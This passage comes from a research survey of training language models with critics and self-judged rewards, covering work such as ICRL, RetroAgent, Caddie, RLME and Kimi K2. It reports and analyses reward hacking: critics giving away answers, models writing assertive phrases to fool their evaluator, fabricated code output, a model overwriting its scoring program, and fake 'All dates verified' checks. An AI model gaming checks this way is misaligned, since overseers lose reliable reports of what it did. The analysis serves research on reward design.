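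### How much joint training gained

These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on its first attempt, without a critique:

| Benchmark | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | ICRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| WebShop | 71.5% | 73.5% | 76.0% |
| Question answering, average of four sets | 33.0% | 36.4% | 37.5% |
| Maths, average of five sets | 68.3% | 73.3% | 75.3% |

Critique-GRPO, described earlier, is a closer comparison to ICRL than GRPO is, because it also trains on revised attempts and uses self-critique but does not train the critic. It achieves most of ICRL's gain over GRPO. ICRL's remaining lead of zero to 2.5 points could come from training the critic, from the weights or from chance.

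The ablations don't establish how much joint training matters. Averaged over the four kinds of task, removing the weights lowered the score from 69.8% to 67.8%, and pooling the advantages lowered it to 68.4%. Lin and colleagues didn't test ICRL with a frozen critic, which would have shown the effect directly.

ICRL compared critics by letting the trained solver retry its failures. On ALFWorld, the solver's success rate rose from 90.5% to 95.0% with its own critiques and to 94.5% with critiques from Qwen3-32B. On WebShop, it rose from 76.0% to 78.5% with its own critiques and to 80.0% with Qwen3-32B's. ICRL's critiques were much shorter, averaging 57 tokens on ALFWorld compared with 527 for the larger model. But the comparison didn't include a retry without a critique or an untrained 8B critic, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training the critic.

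### RetroAgent: a number and a lesson

ICRL's critique helps with an immediate retry of the same task. *RetroAgent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, March 2026) uses reflection to score partial progress and to store lessons for similar tasks. After each episode, the model that acted estimates the share of subtasks it completed (φ), predicts whether the episode succeeded and writes a lesson.

The estimate earns the attempt a bonus of

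max(0, φ − Φ)

where Φ is the highest success rate that any earlier group of attempts reached on that task. For example, a WebShop task has four subtasks: searching, filtering, selecting and buying. An attempt that completes three of them has φ = 0.75. If the best earlier group succeeded 25% of the time, the bonus is 0.5. Once a group has succeeded 75% of the time, the same partial progress earns nothing.

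Success is worth 10, so the bonus is normally small. But if every attempt in a group fails, the rewards differ only in their bonuses, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which scales these differences up to full-sized advantages. The agent can then learn from failures that would otherwise give it no training signal, but what it learns depends entirely on its own estimate of progress.

RetroAgent stores the lessons in a memory. It selects lessons based on how similar the current task is to the one each lesson came from and how well earlier attempts with that lesson did, and it favours lessons that it has rarely tried. Only half of the training attempts receive lessons, so the agent also practises without them.

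The reflection step has two versions. In the untrained version, the model is told whether an attempt succeeded and sees an earlier attempt that had the opposite outcome. In the trained version, the model sees only the attempt and is rewarded for correctly predicting whether that attempt succeeded. The table shows what each part added on WebShop with Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9% |
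| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7% |
| With discounted returns and the progress bonus | 79.7% |
| With discounted returns and lessons | 78.6% |
| With all three, untrained reflection | 78.9% |
| With all three, trained reflection | 82.3% |
| The same trained agent, without lessons at test time | 77.1% |

About half of RetroAgent's 15.4-point gain over GRPO comes from how it calculates returns, which is unrelated to reflection. It assigns the final reward to every step and adds up the discounted values. By the published formula, a successful ten-step attempt therefore gets about 1.8 times the return of a successful five-step one, which may encourage the agent to check more products before buying.

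The number alone adds 5.0 points over GRPO with discounted returns, the lessons alone add 3.9, and both together with untrained reflection add 4.2. The standard deviations over three runs range from 1.6 to 3.6 points, so the order of these three versions could be due to chance. How the agent chooses lessons also matters, since choosing them by similarity alone lowered success from 74.7% to 70.1%.

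Without lessons at test time, the trained agent's lead over GRPO with discounted returns shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.4, so about two thirds of that lead depends on having lessons in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues, however, describe the drop in performance as minor and conclude that the weights have largely absorbed the feedback.

The trained version also beat GRPO on ALFWorld (95.6% to 77.3%), Minesweeper (48.2% to 39.3%) and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (38.3% to 11.2%). But training the reflection step doesn't always help. With Llama-3.1-8B on Sokoban, the version with trained reflection reached 24.5%, while the version with untrained reflection reached 39.1%. The researchers suspect that learning to reflect interfered with learning to act.

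### What a critic's reward should measure

RetroAgent rewards the critic for an accurate verdict. On WebShop, an untrained critic's accuracy fell as the agent improved, while the trained critic's accuracy recovered from an early dip. The agent's success rate was 75.8% with the reflection reward's weight set to zero and 82.3% with it at its normal value.

However, the reward doesn't measure whether the lesson is useful, so training reinforces every token of a reflection with a correct verdict, even if its lesson is useless. More accurate verdicts also don't guarantee better results. Another trained version of the critic, which could see an earlier attempt, had the most accurate verdicts, but the agent's success rate was only 77.1%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this critic learned to compare two attempts instead of judging a single one.

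Another problem is that the published formula, read literally, gives no reward for correctly predicting failure. It multiplies a correct prediction by the episode's reward, which is 0 after a failure, so a critic would do best by always predicting success. The paper describes the reward as a measure of accuracy, so the code may differ from the formula.

ICRL and Caddie reward the critic based on how well the agent does afterwards, which directly measures whether the critique helped, but a single result is noisy. The date critic might wrongly blame a library and still be rewarded because the agent happens to read the whole column on its next try. It might also describe the problem correctly and get no reward because the agent makes a different mistake.

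Caddie compares critiques more fairly. It stops an attempt partway through, has the critic write 16 critiques of the same situation, and lets the agent continue separately with each one. The final outcomes then train the critic with a method similar to GRPO's. The critic and the agent start from the same model, but only the critic's weights change, so it becomes a separate model and this is not self-critique.

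On MuSiQue with supplied passages, Caddie's trained critic raised the original agent's score from 21.6% to 46.9%, while the same critic before training raised it only to 23.3%. On ALFWorld, the trained critic raised success from 23.8% to 49.7%, but the untrained one lowered it to 20.2%. The trained critic also raised the MuSiQue score of Kimi K3, a much larger model, from 38.6% to 51.0%. When Kimi K3 criticised its own work without training for the role, its score fell to 30.2%.

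In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) combine the two kinds of reward. They study creative writing and research reports, where no test can confirm success. They first compared small and large critics, keeping the draft and the revising model the same. A judge model rated the larger critics' feedback higher, but on average the revisions were hardly better. When a larger model revised the draft using the same critiques, it followed them more closely and improved the text more, so a good critique has to suit the model that will use it.

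The reward, TAIScore, is a single score from 1 to 10 that a judge model gives based on the instruction, draft, critique and revision together. The score depends on whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the writer followed it, whether the intended part improved, and whether the revision still follows the instruction. Training alternates between the critic and the writer, which learns to prefer successful revisions to its first drafts. The two are trained separately, unlike the shared model in ICRL and RetroAgent.

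| Critic | Weights shared with the agent? | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| ICRL | Yes | A successful or improved retry |
| RetroAgent, trained version | Yes | A correct prediction of success |
| Caddie | No | Success in the rest of the attempt |
| TAIScore | No | A judge's score for the critique and revision together |

An 8B critic trained with TAIScore outperformed both an untrained 120B critic and critics trained only on critique quality or only on the quality of the final text. Alternating between critic and agent training raised Qwen3-8B's WritingBench score from 72.33 to 76.72. These results support combining the two rewards for writing, but models scored the text in both training and evaluation, so some of the gain may reflect their shared preferences. On tasks with reliable tests, the outcome is easier to measure and harder to exploit than a model's judgment.

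### When the critic gives away the answer

If a critic's reward depends on the agent's success, the critic can earn it by solving the task and giving the agent the solution. Polezhaev and colleagues saw this when they trained a critic on maths problems. After a few hundred training steps, the critic increasingly wrote solutions that the agent could follow directly.

Suppose the critic writes four critiques of one attempt, and the agent continues several times from each. The agent always succeeds after a critique that gives a correct full solution, never after one that gives a wrong solution, and 60% and 40% of the time after two that give general advice. The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the advantages are +1.39 for the correct solution, −1.39 for the wrong one, and +0.28 and −0.28 for the advice. At first, solutions and advice have the same average reward.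 But training makes correct solutions more likely and wrong ones less likely, so solving the problem soon brings the critic a higher average reward than giving advice.

Caddie's main safeguard is to train on tasks that require further searches or actions, so that the critic doesn't have the whole solution in advance. This doesn't fully prevent the problem. The MuSiQue critic was instructed not to answer the question, yet on DeepDive, a set of web research questions, it told an agent to return a specific paper title as its final answer. The advice was useful because the agent had already found the title and only needed to stop searching. In a customer-service task, the critic named the function to call and the exact item number.

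ICRL's critic doesn't see the correct answer, and its prompt forbids it from writing out actions. But if it works out a maths answer and includes it in a tip, the critic still earns the full reward when the solver copies the answer. The weights limit the damage to the solver. If the critique raises the probability of the answer token from 0.02 to 0.98, the solver learns from that token with a weight of only 0.02. The weights don't discourage the critic from giving the answer again, though.

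RetroAgent's trained critic has no direct incentive to reveal answers, because its reward depends only on the verdict. TAIScore checks that a critique is specific and that the writer follows it, but none of its four criteria penalises a critic for supplying the new text itself.

### Knowing what the agent doesn't

Critics can also be useful because they have information that the agent lacks. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes CAFT, in which the critic sees the reference actions and the evaluation criteria. The critic reviews every step of an agent's attempt, explains each mistake and writes a corrected action.

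For each mistake, training keeps the wrong action in the prompt and adds a message that it was incorrect. The agent then learns to write the critique followed by the corrected action. At test time, the agent acts without a critique or a request to write one. The critic receives no reward, so training doesn't encourage it to reveal answers. The tests also use new tasks, on which a memorised answer wouldn't help.

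The researchers trained four models on simulated customer service and on WebShop, with Gemma 4 31B as the critic. Training on both critiques and corrected actions beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight combinations of model and task, by an average of 8.4 points. Training on critiques alone also beat training on corrected actions alone in all eight, by an average of 5.0 points. The gap was 17.7 points in one combination and averaged 3.1 in the other seven. The explanations in the critiques seem to teach the models something beyond the right action, although a critique can also state that action in words.

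For three of the four models, the critic was a separate, larger model. In customer service, hiding the reference actions and evaluation criteria from the critic lowered these agents' scores by 7.5 points on average. Replacing its detailed instructions with minimal ones mattered less, and one agent even did slightly better. Training on the critiques improved all three agents even when the critic couldn't see the reference actions and criteria.

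Only Gemma 4 31B learned from critiques it wrote itself. Its success rose from 65.1% to 69.4% in customer service and from 53.1% to 61.0% on WebShop. When trained on its corrected actions alone, it reached 66.7% and 59.6%, so the critiques added only 2.7 and 1.4 points. Zeng and colleagues didn't test this self-critique without the reference information, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model could have improved by its own judgement alone. After a second round of attempts, critiques and training, it reached 62.1% on WebShop but fell back to 65.4% in customer service, close to its original 65.1%.

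## RLME: a model learns to fool its own judgement

ICRL and RetroAgent still take part of their reward from true outcomes in the environment. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, January 2026) introduced RLME, which trains a model only on its own judgements of its answers. RLME at first worked about as well as training on true answers, but longer training made the model much worse.

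### One question as the reward

On a maths problem, RLME works as follows:

1. The model writes six solutions, each ending in a boxed whole number.
2. A program copies the problem, the full solution and the boxed number into a new prompt.
3. The prompt ends with the question "Is the answer correct?" The same model, now acting as the evaluator, gives a probability for the reply "Yes".
4. The logarithm of that probability is the reward. A solution's advantage is its reward minus the average for the six.

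A probability of 0.9 gives a reward of −0.11, and a probability of 0.2 gives −1.61. The evaluator outputs no explanation, so the model's judgement affects the weights only through a number. Rentschler and Roberts call the question a *meta-question* because the same wording works for every problem in a dataset.

RLME training on GSM8K, the school maths dataset, raised Qwen3-4B-Base's accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, using each problem once. Over six runs, the model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model given a reward of 1 for matching the true answer and 0 otherwise.

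The model probably had much of this skill from the start. Qwen3-4B-Base had no training in following instructions, and a solution counted as right only if its last box held a bare whole number. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a GSM8K score of 85.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a smaller and older relative that had such training. The evaluator was also told to reject any answer it couldn't find because of formatting, so the reward directly encouraged the right format.

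A live evaluator, which used the model's current weights, gave nearly the same results as a frozen copy of the original model. In SDPO, by contrast, training broke down if the teacher changed as fast as the student. Replacing the evaluator with another model affected the results less than replacing the model in training. Rentschler and Roberts take this to suggest that checking an answer is easier than finding one.

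Other meta-questions can reward qualities that an answer key doesn't measure. In one experiment, each training problem came with its true answer, and each test problem came with a random one. Models trained on true answers or on "Is the answer correct?" learned to work towards whatever answer they were given. One model correctly worked out a total of 366 downloads, then invented a figure to reach the 540 in its prompt. When the meta-question was whether the solution led logically to its answer, even if that answer was wrong, the model got over 80% of the test problems right. But the evaluator could see the true answers during training, so this experiment doesn't show that the model could have learned to reason this way without them.

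### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Rentschler and Roberts then repeated the GSM8K experiment and kept training long after accuracy had levelled off. The reward kept rising, but accuracy fell sharply. The solutions became formulaic, with constant repetition of the final answer and phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

In one problem, Danny has ordered $15 worth of food and needs to reach $18 for free delivery, so the right answer is $3. The model gave an answer of 12 before doing any arithmetic. It then put the total at $18 and wrote "18 - 18 + 12 = 12". The solution looks orderly and is consistent throughout, which was apparently enough for the evaluator to accept it.

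Rentschler and Roberts compare the evaluator's behaviour to acquiescence bias, the tendency of people in surveys to agree with a statement regardless of its content. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but knowing when to stop requires the correct answers. Freezing the evaluator isn't reliable either. With frozen SmolLM3 and Gemma 3 models as evaluators, accuracy peaked and began to decline even in the shorter experiments.

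### When errors only slow learning

To see why a flawed evaluator can work at first and fail later, suppose it simply accepts or rejects each answer, for a reward of 1 or 0. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right, a the share of right answers that the evaluator accepts, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The expected reward is

R = pa + (1 − p)b

If a and b are fixed, the model can raise R only by changing p, and each unit of p adds a − b. As long as a is greater than b, the evaluator's errors weaken the signal but don't reverse it. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.3, the signal is 60% as strong as it would be without errors.

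Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work this out for GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation σ of the rewards. On average, the advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

(a − b)/σ

At p = 0.5, this is about 1.22 for the evaluator above and 2 for a perfect one. In their simplified model, accuracy eventually becomes perfect with any evaluator that has a > b, provided the language model sometimes finds the right answer. If a = b, the language model doesn't systematically improve, and if a < b, wrong answers take over. They saw the same switch from learning to unlearning when they corrupted the rewards for Python programming tasks.

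Other experiments also mostly show that training can tolerate random errors. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), accepting 10% of wrong answers lowered GRPO's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 46.8. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of evaluator errors. In one, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for only 30% of questions, so the simplified model overestimates how well some real models tolerate errors.

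### When the model can change the error rate

In RLME, a and b change with how the model writes. With a = 0.9, b = 0.3 and p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.60. Raising p by 0.1 adds 0.06. If the model instead writes more convincing wrong answers and b rises by 0.2, the reward increases by 0.10, even though the model solves no more problems. The rise in b also reduces a − b from 0.6 to 0.4, so the same improvement in accuracy would then add only 0.04.

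The table shows how much each change adds to the expected reward, starting from a = 0.9 and b = 0.3.

| Change | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p rises by 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| b rises by 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| a rises by 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

RLME's reward is a log-probability, but the formula still holds if a and b stand for the average rewards of right and wrong answers.

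The last column may explain why RLME collapsed only after reaching high accuracy. When 90% of answers are right, making them more convincing raises the reward more than solving the remaining problems does, while making wrong answers more convincing adds little. The model could therefore have picked up its assertive phrases from right answers, where they do no harm, and then used them in wrong ones. Once the evaluator accepts almost everything, the reward no longer favours accuracy. Accuracy fell so sharply that formulaic wrong answers may eventually have scored higher than ordinary right ones, making b greater than a. Separate scores for right and wrong answers would test this explanation, but Rentschler and Roberts didn't report them.

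In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that a model can trigger. They trained small models on sums with decimals and deliberately added faults to the evaluator. Random errors only delayed learning, as did wrongly rejecting right answers in a certain format. When the evaluator accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, it was soon accepting nearly every wrong answer, and accuracy stopped improving.

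In two other versions, the evaluator accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic correctly. Its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% when the evaluator had no faults, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. The model had learned to write Python code, which was never run, and make up the output. For 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which equals 79.637, it gave −33.054.

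Egashira and colleagues found that training could collapse even when the evaluator accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Whether training collapses depends on how often the model already produces the trigger and how much reward the trigger adds. An evaluator's error rate on a fixed set of answers therefore doesn't show whether it is safe to train against.

The same thing happens with real evaluators. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language-model judge tended to accept answers that opened as if they were about to reason. After another model was trained against this judge, 94% of that model's outputs were just "Thought Process:".

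False acceptances can also become more common without any hacking, because a better model's mistakes are more plausible. Gupta and Joshi cite an evaluator that rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger one's. That corresponds to b rising from 0.32 to 0.83, which would leave almost no signal if a stayed at 0.9.

### Four evaluators and a few true answers

Rentschler and Roberts tried to prevent the collapse by averaging the rewards from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen copies of Llama 3.2, SmolLM3 and Mistral Nemo. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed.

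Averaging across evaluators evens out random differences between them but doesn't remove errors they share, so a phrase that convinces most of them still raises the reward. Shared errors seem to be common even among much stronger models. Gupta and Joshi report that nine leading models used as judges provide only about as much information as two independent judges.

Showing the evaluator some true answers worked much better. For a small share of the training problems, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct number in the evaluator's prompt before asking whether the answer was correct. With true answers on 10% of problems, accuracy stayed stable. With 1%, it declined only slightly. (Kimi K2, a much larger model, ties its self-judgement to checkable tasks in a similar way.)

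Surprisingly, true answers on 1% of problems are enough. With a yes-or-no reward, raising b by 0.2 would still add 0.10 on the other 99%, so the average gain would barely change. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the true answers anchor how the evaluator judges correctness, but they don't test how this happens.

The logarithm in RLME's reward may be part of the explanation. Suppose an assertive phrase raises the probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, which adds about 0.10 to the reward. If the evaluator detects a wrong answer, it might give "Yes" a probability of only 0.0001, which makes the reward about 9.1 lower than at 0.90. Averaged over all problems, a penalty of 9.1 on 1% of them comes to 0.09, which nearly cancels the gain. The penalty only has an effect if the model sometimes solves those problems, since otherwise all six solutions to a problem get the same penalty and nothing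 changes.

The result comes from one small model on easy maths problems, and a longer run might still have collapsed. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that a model sometimes kept hacking the reward on unlabelled problems even when the labelled problems gave reasonable signals.

### Rewarding the majority answer

Training can reward agreement among a model's answers instead of relying on the model's judgement of whether an answer is right. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one earns a reward of 1. This makes persuasive phrases useless, but the method can fail in a different way.

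Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model answers three times. A right answer earns the reward unless both of the others are wrong, and a wrong answer earns it unless both of the others are right. This gives

a = 1 − (1 − p)²

b = 1 − p²

a − b = 2p − 1

Training therefore helps if the model is right more than half the time and does harm if it is right less often than that. At p = 0.4, a is 0.64 and b is 0.84. If p falls to 0.2, a falls to 0.36 and b rises to 0.96, so the push towards the wrong answer gets stronger. The expected reward also rises, from 0.76 to 0.84, and reaches 1 when every answer is wrong.

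Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version for any number of possible answers, using a simplified model in which training can adjust each answer's probability separately. If the most common answer always earns the reward, every update makes it more probable, and its probability approaches 1 whether or not it is correct. The proof assumes that the vote always picks the model's most probable answer. That assumption fails in the three-sample example, where the right answer still wins 35% of the votes at p = 0.4, so a small wrong majority can sometimes reverse by chance.

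*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern of early gains and later decline for five rewards based on a model's confidence or its agreement with itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. Majority voting at first matched or beat training on true answers, but even the most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In a separate test, they trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, using its confidence as the reward. Only three answers changed between right and wrong, and on the other 22 problems the model became more certain of its original answer.

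A model that learns wrong answers to some problems doesn't always get worse at others. He et al. trained the model on 32 problems where the majority answer was almost always wrong. The model settled on the wrong answers, but its scores on two other maths tests rose. Runs with up to 128 training problems were stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more collapsed.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes an explanation for why more problems make things worse. In extreme cases of collapse, a model gives the same answer to every problem, which training on each problem separately wouldn't produce. Ding's model has N problems with two possible answers each. The number zᵢ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer over the other on problem i, and it changes at the rate

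(η/N)F(zᵢ) + ηλ²⟨F⟩

where η is the learning rate, F is the push towards the current majority answer, ⟨F⟩ is its average over all problems, and λ is how strongly the problems share parameters. The first term is training on the problem itself, which slows down as N grows because each problem gets a smaller share of the updates. The second is a shift that affects all problems at once, such as a preference for a certain number, and it doesn't slow down.

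A small preference shared across problems can grow while the model is still undecided on most of them. It can take over when there are many problems, but with few, the model settles on separate answers before the preference becomes strong. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented the collapse, and restoring the direction made the collapse return. The theory covers voting, not RLME, but a phrase like "this is the correct answer" is a similar shortcut because it can raise the reward on any problem.

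Self-scored training doesn't always end in collapse. He and colleagues also had models judge their own solutions to a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Around step 200, the model began to exploit its own judgement and the accuracy of its self-assigned rewards dropped, but the accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Checking a solution to this puzzle takes only a short calculation, whereas checking a GSM8K solution means working out whether the whole chain of reasoning fits the question, which is nearly as hard as solving the problem. Even on the puzzle, though, the small base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking instruction, while its instruction-trained version learned with both.

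### From single answers to agents

All of these experiments use tasks with a single short answer. An agent's trajectory is harder to vote on because two correct solutions can look very different. Five correct date parsers, for example, might share hardly any code. A program could compare the dates they return, but He et al. note that many general tasks lack a way to extract and compare answers, which majority voting needs.

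Agents also fail more often on long tasks, which makes hacking more rewarding. In the first column of the earlier table, where only 10% of attempts succeed, making failures more convincing adds three times as much reward as succeeding more often. A long trajectory also gives the agent more chances to claim success and the evaluator more steps in which to miss a mistake. Models often missed the subtle errors in BenchTrace's group travel tasks.

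Unlike a maths solution in RLME, a trajectory can also contain outside evidence. In the date example, a failed test in the log gives the evaluator a good reason to reject the attempt, however confident the agent sounds. But the agent chooses which commands to run, so it could write a script that prints "All dates verified" without checking anything. The evaluator would have to read the script to tell this from a real test.

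A wrong solution can pass even real tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an attacker, given repeated tries, found a wrong patch that passed the tests on 28.5% of a sample of real software tasks. Some agents can also change the test itself. In another study they review, Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that scored its work. By the end of training, it did so in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the tasks.

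## Kimi K2: tying self-judgement to checkable tasks

A few true answers kept RLME's training stable, but they were for the same kind of maths problem that the model was practising. Emails and short stories have no true answers, so training on them needs other outside evidence. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, tried to get that evidence from tasks that a program can check. *Kimi K2*, its July 2025 report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes the method.

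In Kimi K2's reinforcement learning, the reward for maths problems, logic puzzles and programming comes mostly from known answers and tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compares its own responses, and these comparisons determine the reward.

### Ranking four emails

Suppose the task is to write to the supplier in the date example and ask which date format its files use. Training on this prompt would work as follows:

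1. K2 writes several emails.
2. K2, now acting as the evaluator, compares the emails in pairs against written criteria.
3. The results of the comparisons become a reward for each email.
4. Training makes emails with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable.

The model in step 2, which Moonshot calls a critic, works as an evaluator because only its preferences affect the weights. K2 first learned this role from public and in-house preference examples, before reinforcement learning began.

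*Kimi K2* doesn't give the formula for step 3. The simplest choice would be to reward each email with the share of its comparisons that it wins. If four emails win three, two, one and none of their three comparisons, their rewards are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, which average 0.5 however good or bad the emails are. The best of four rude emails would still get a positive advantage. The average reward also couldn't rise during training, so it couldn't be used to detect progress or reward hacking.

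For step 4, training minimises the average of

(r − r̄ − τ log(p′/p))²

where r is the email's reward, r̄ is the average for the group, p and p′ are the email's old and new probabilities, and τ controls the size of the change. The expression is zero when

p′ = p · e^((r − r̄)/τ)

With τ = 1, training would aim to make the best email 1.65 times as probable as before and the worst 0.61 times as probable. A larger τ makes these changes smaller.

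### Written criteria and two bans

The evaluator uses three kinds of criteria. The *core* criteria describe how Moonshot wants its assistant to behave:

- **Clarity and relevance:** The response answers the request without unnecessary detail, and gives a single answer when the user asks for a choice.
- **Fluency and engagement:** The response suits the conversation in tone and adds useful observations.
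- **Objectivity:** The response deals with the substance of the request, without flattery or remarks about the question itself.

The *prescriptive* criteria are bans meant to prevent reward hacking, and the report's appendix lists two. A response must not open by complimenting the user or the question, as in "Good question!" It also must not explain why it is good or how it fulfils the request. An email draft that ends with "This version is short and polite, as you asked" would break the second rule. Both rules ban text that could sway the evaluator without improving the response, much like the assertive phrases in RLME.

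Moonshot's staff write the third kind of criteria for particular types of instruction. The evaluator may weigh criteria against its own preferences unless Moonshot makes them mandatory. This lets the evaluator penalise a fault that no criterion mentions, but makes the standard behind the reward harder to inspect.

Moonshot acknowledges that these criteria may favour responses that sound confident, even when the question is ambiguous or subjective. The bans discourage disclaimers and phrases such as "I might be wrong", and the clarity criterion rewards a single decisive answer. As a result, K2 may sometimes overstate its certainty. (The two bans in the appendix don't mention hedging, so the evaluator's full instructions may have been longer.)

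Another weakness is that none of the published criteria requires the response to be true. The staff's criteria may cover accuracy for some prompts, and a separate model checks for factual claims that the material in the prompt doesn't support. But if the prompt contains no such material, a confident false answer could meet every published criterion.

### Updating the evaluator with test results

Moonshot also uses K2's attempts at checkable tasks to update the evaluator throughout training. *Kimi K2* doesn't give the exact training objective, but it could work like this. Suppose one attempt at the date parser ends with "All dates verified" and fails the test, while another ends without comment and passes. If the evaluator prefers the first attempt, the test result exposes the error, and training can correct it. The attempts come from the current version of the model, so the evaluator keeps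 training on the model's latest mistakes, including new ways of making wrong work look right. RuHarness kept its critic up to date by changing the written criteria, whereas Moonshot changes the evaluator's weights.

The method assumes that what the evaluator learns from checkable tasks also improves its judgement of open-ended work. Some of it probably does, since an evaluator that has learned to distrust "All dates verified" may also distrust an email draft that praises itself. But a parser test can't check whether an email is too blunt or a story is dull. K2 might also learn to use a phrase that sways the evaluator only in stories. That phrase would never appear in an attempt at a maths problem, so the checkable tasks wouldn't teach the evaluator to ignore it.

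Moonshot didn't test this assumption separately. It credits the method with improvements in creative writing and in understanding what users want, but doesn't compare the updated evaluator with an unchanged one. The finished model did well on open-ended tasks. Its win rate was 85.0% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where another model judges the responses, compared with 59.3% for DeepSeek-V3. In a public ranking based on more than 3,000 blind votes by users, it came fifth overall and first among open models. These results reflect everything that went into K2, including its size and training data, so they are weak evidence about the evaluator. A direct test would be to train K2 with and without the updates, then check how often each evaluator agrees with people about stories and emails.

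### What Moonshot kept in later models

In February 2026, *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* extended this kind of reward from conversations to agents. Programs still score tasks with checkable results. Language models then evaluate qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and the look of a finished document, including for coding and search agents. An agent can therefore get both a program's score and a model's judgement on the same task, which makes transfer between tasks less important.

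K2.5's training also uses several alternative sets of criteria for different kinds of task, to make reward hacking harder. In describing the rewards, Moonshot doesn't say whether it updates the evaluators during training or whether they share weights with the agent. It may have kept the loop without describing it, or dropped it. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (July 2026) mentions reinforcement learning on general, agentic and coding tasks, but not self-critique.

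### When the evaluator misapplies the criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how such rewards fail. It distinguishes between two problems. The evaluator may credit a response with meeting a criterion when it doesn't, or the rubric (the list of criteria for scoring a response) may leave out something important. Updating K2's evaluator might reduce the first problem, but it wouldn't add a missing criterion.

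The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions. Each question had its own weighted criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an evaluator judged the response to meet. The evaluator was a separate model, either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, and stayed fixed during training, so this was not self-critique. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the same responses by the same criteria, but its judgements did not affect training.

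Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the evaluator had started crediting since the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel models rejected.

| Evaluator and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
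| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker evaluator, most of the new credits were eventually false. The same pattern appeared in medicine, in training runs with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models.

A rising exploitation rate doesn't by itself prove that hacking is increasing. If a model gains 60 sound credits and 40 false ones early on, then 20 sound and 40 false later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% even though the model gains no more false credits than before. But GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising after the panel's levelled off, which suggests that false credits were accumulating. Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, support this. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini reached its best score at step 200 and had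 lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end.

The two evaluators made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, although GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many. Of 53,447 false credits, 36% went to responses that met only part of a criterion. In another 35%, the evaluator credited something the response had only implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a related point in place of the required one. For example, if a criterion asks for the supplier's date format and the row that proves it, an evaluator might wrongly credit a response that gives only the format, or one that discusses dates in general.

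These errors concern whether a specific statement is present, and an evaluator might learn to check that more strictly from tasks with known answers. K2's assumption is therefore more plausible for these errors than for judging whether a story is dull. But GPT-OSS-120B still gave false credits throughout training, so a better evaluator makes these errors less common but doesn't eliminate them.

### A stopping signal from the model's own probabilities

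Using three leading models to check every response is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no evaluator, which they call the *self-internalization gap*. The model in training first writes ten responses to each question with the criteria in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable each response is with and without the criteria, and average the following over all tokens:

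log p(token | question, earlier tokens) − log p(token | question, criteria, earlier tokens)

If a token has probability 0.40 without the criteria and 0.50 with them, the log-probability difference is about −0.22. If training raises the first probability to 0.48, the difference shrinks to about −0.04. A difference near zero means the model writes much as it would if it could see the criteria. SDPO trains on a similar comparison, with feedback in the prompt, but here the comparison is used only to monitor training.

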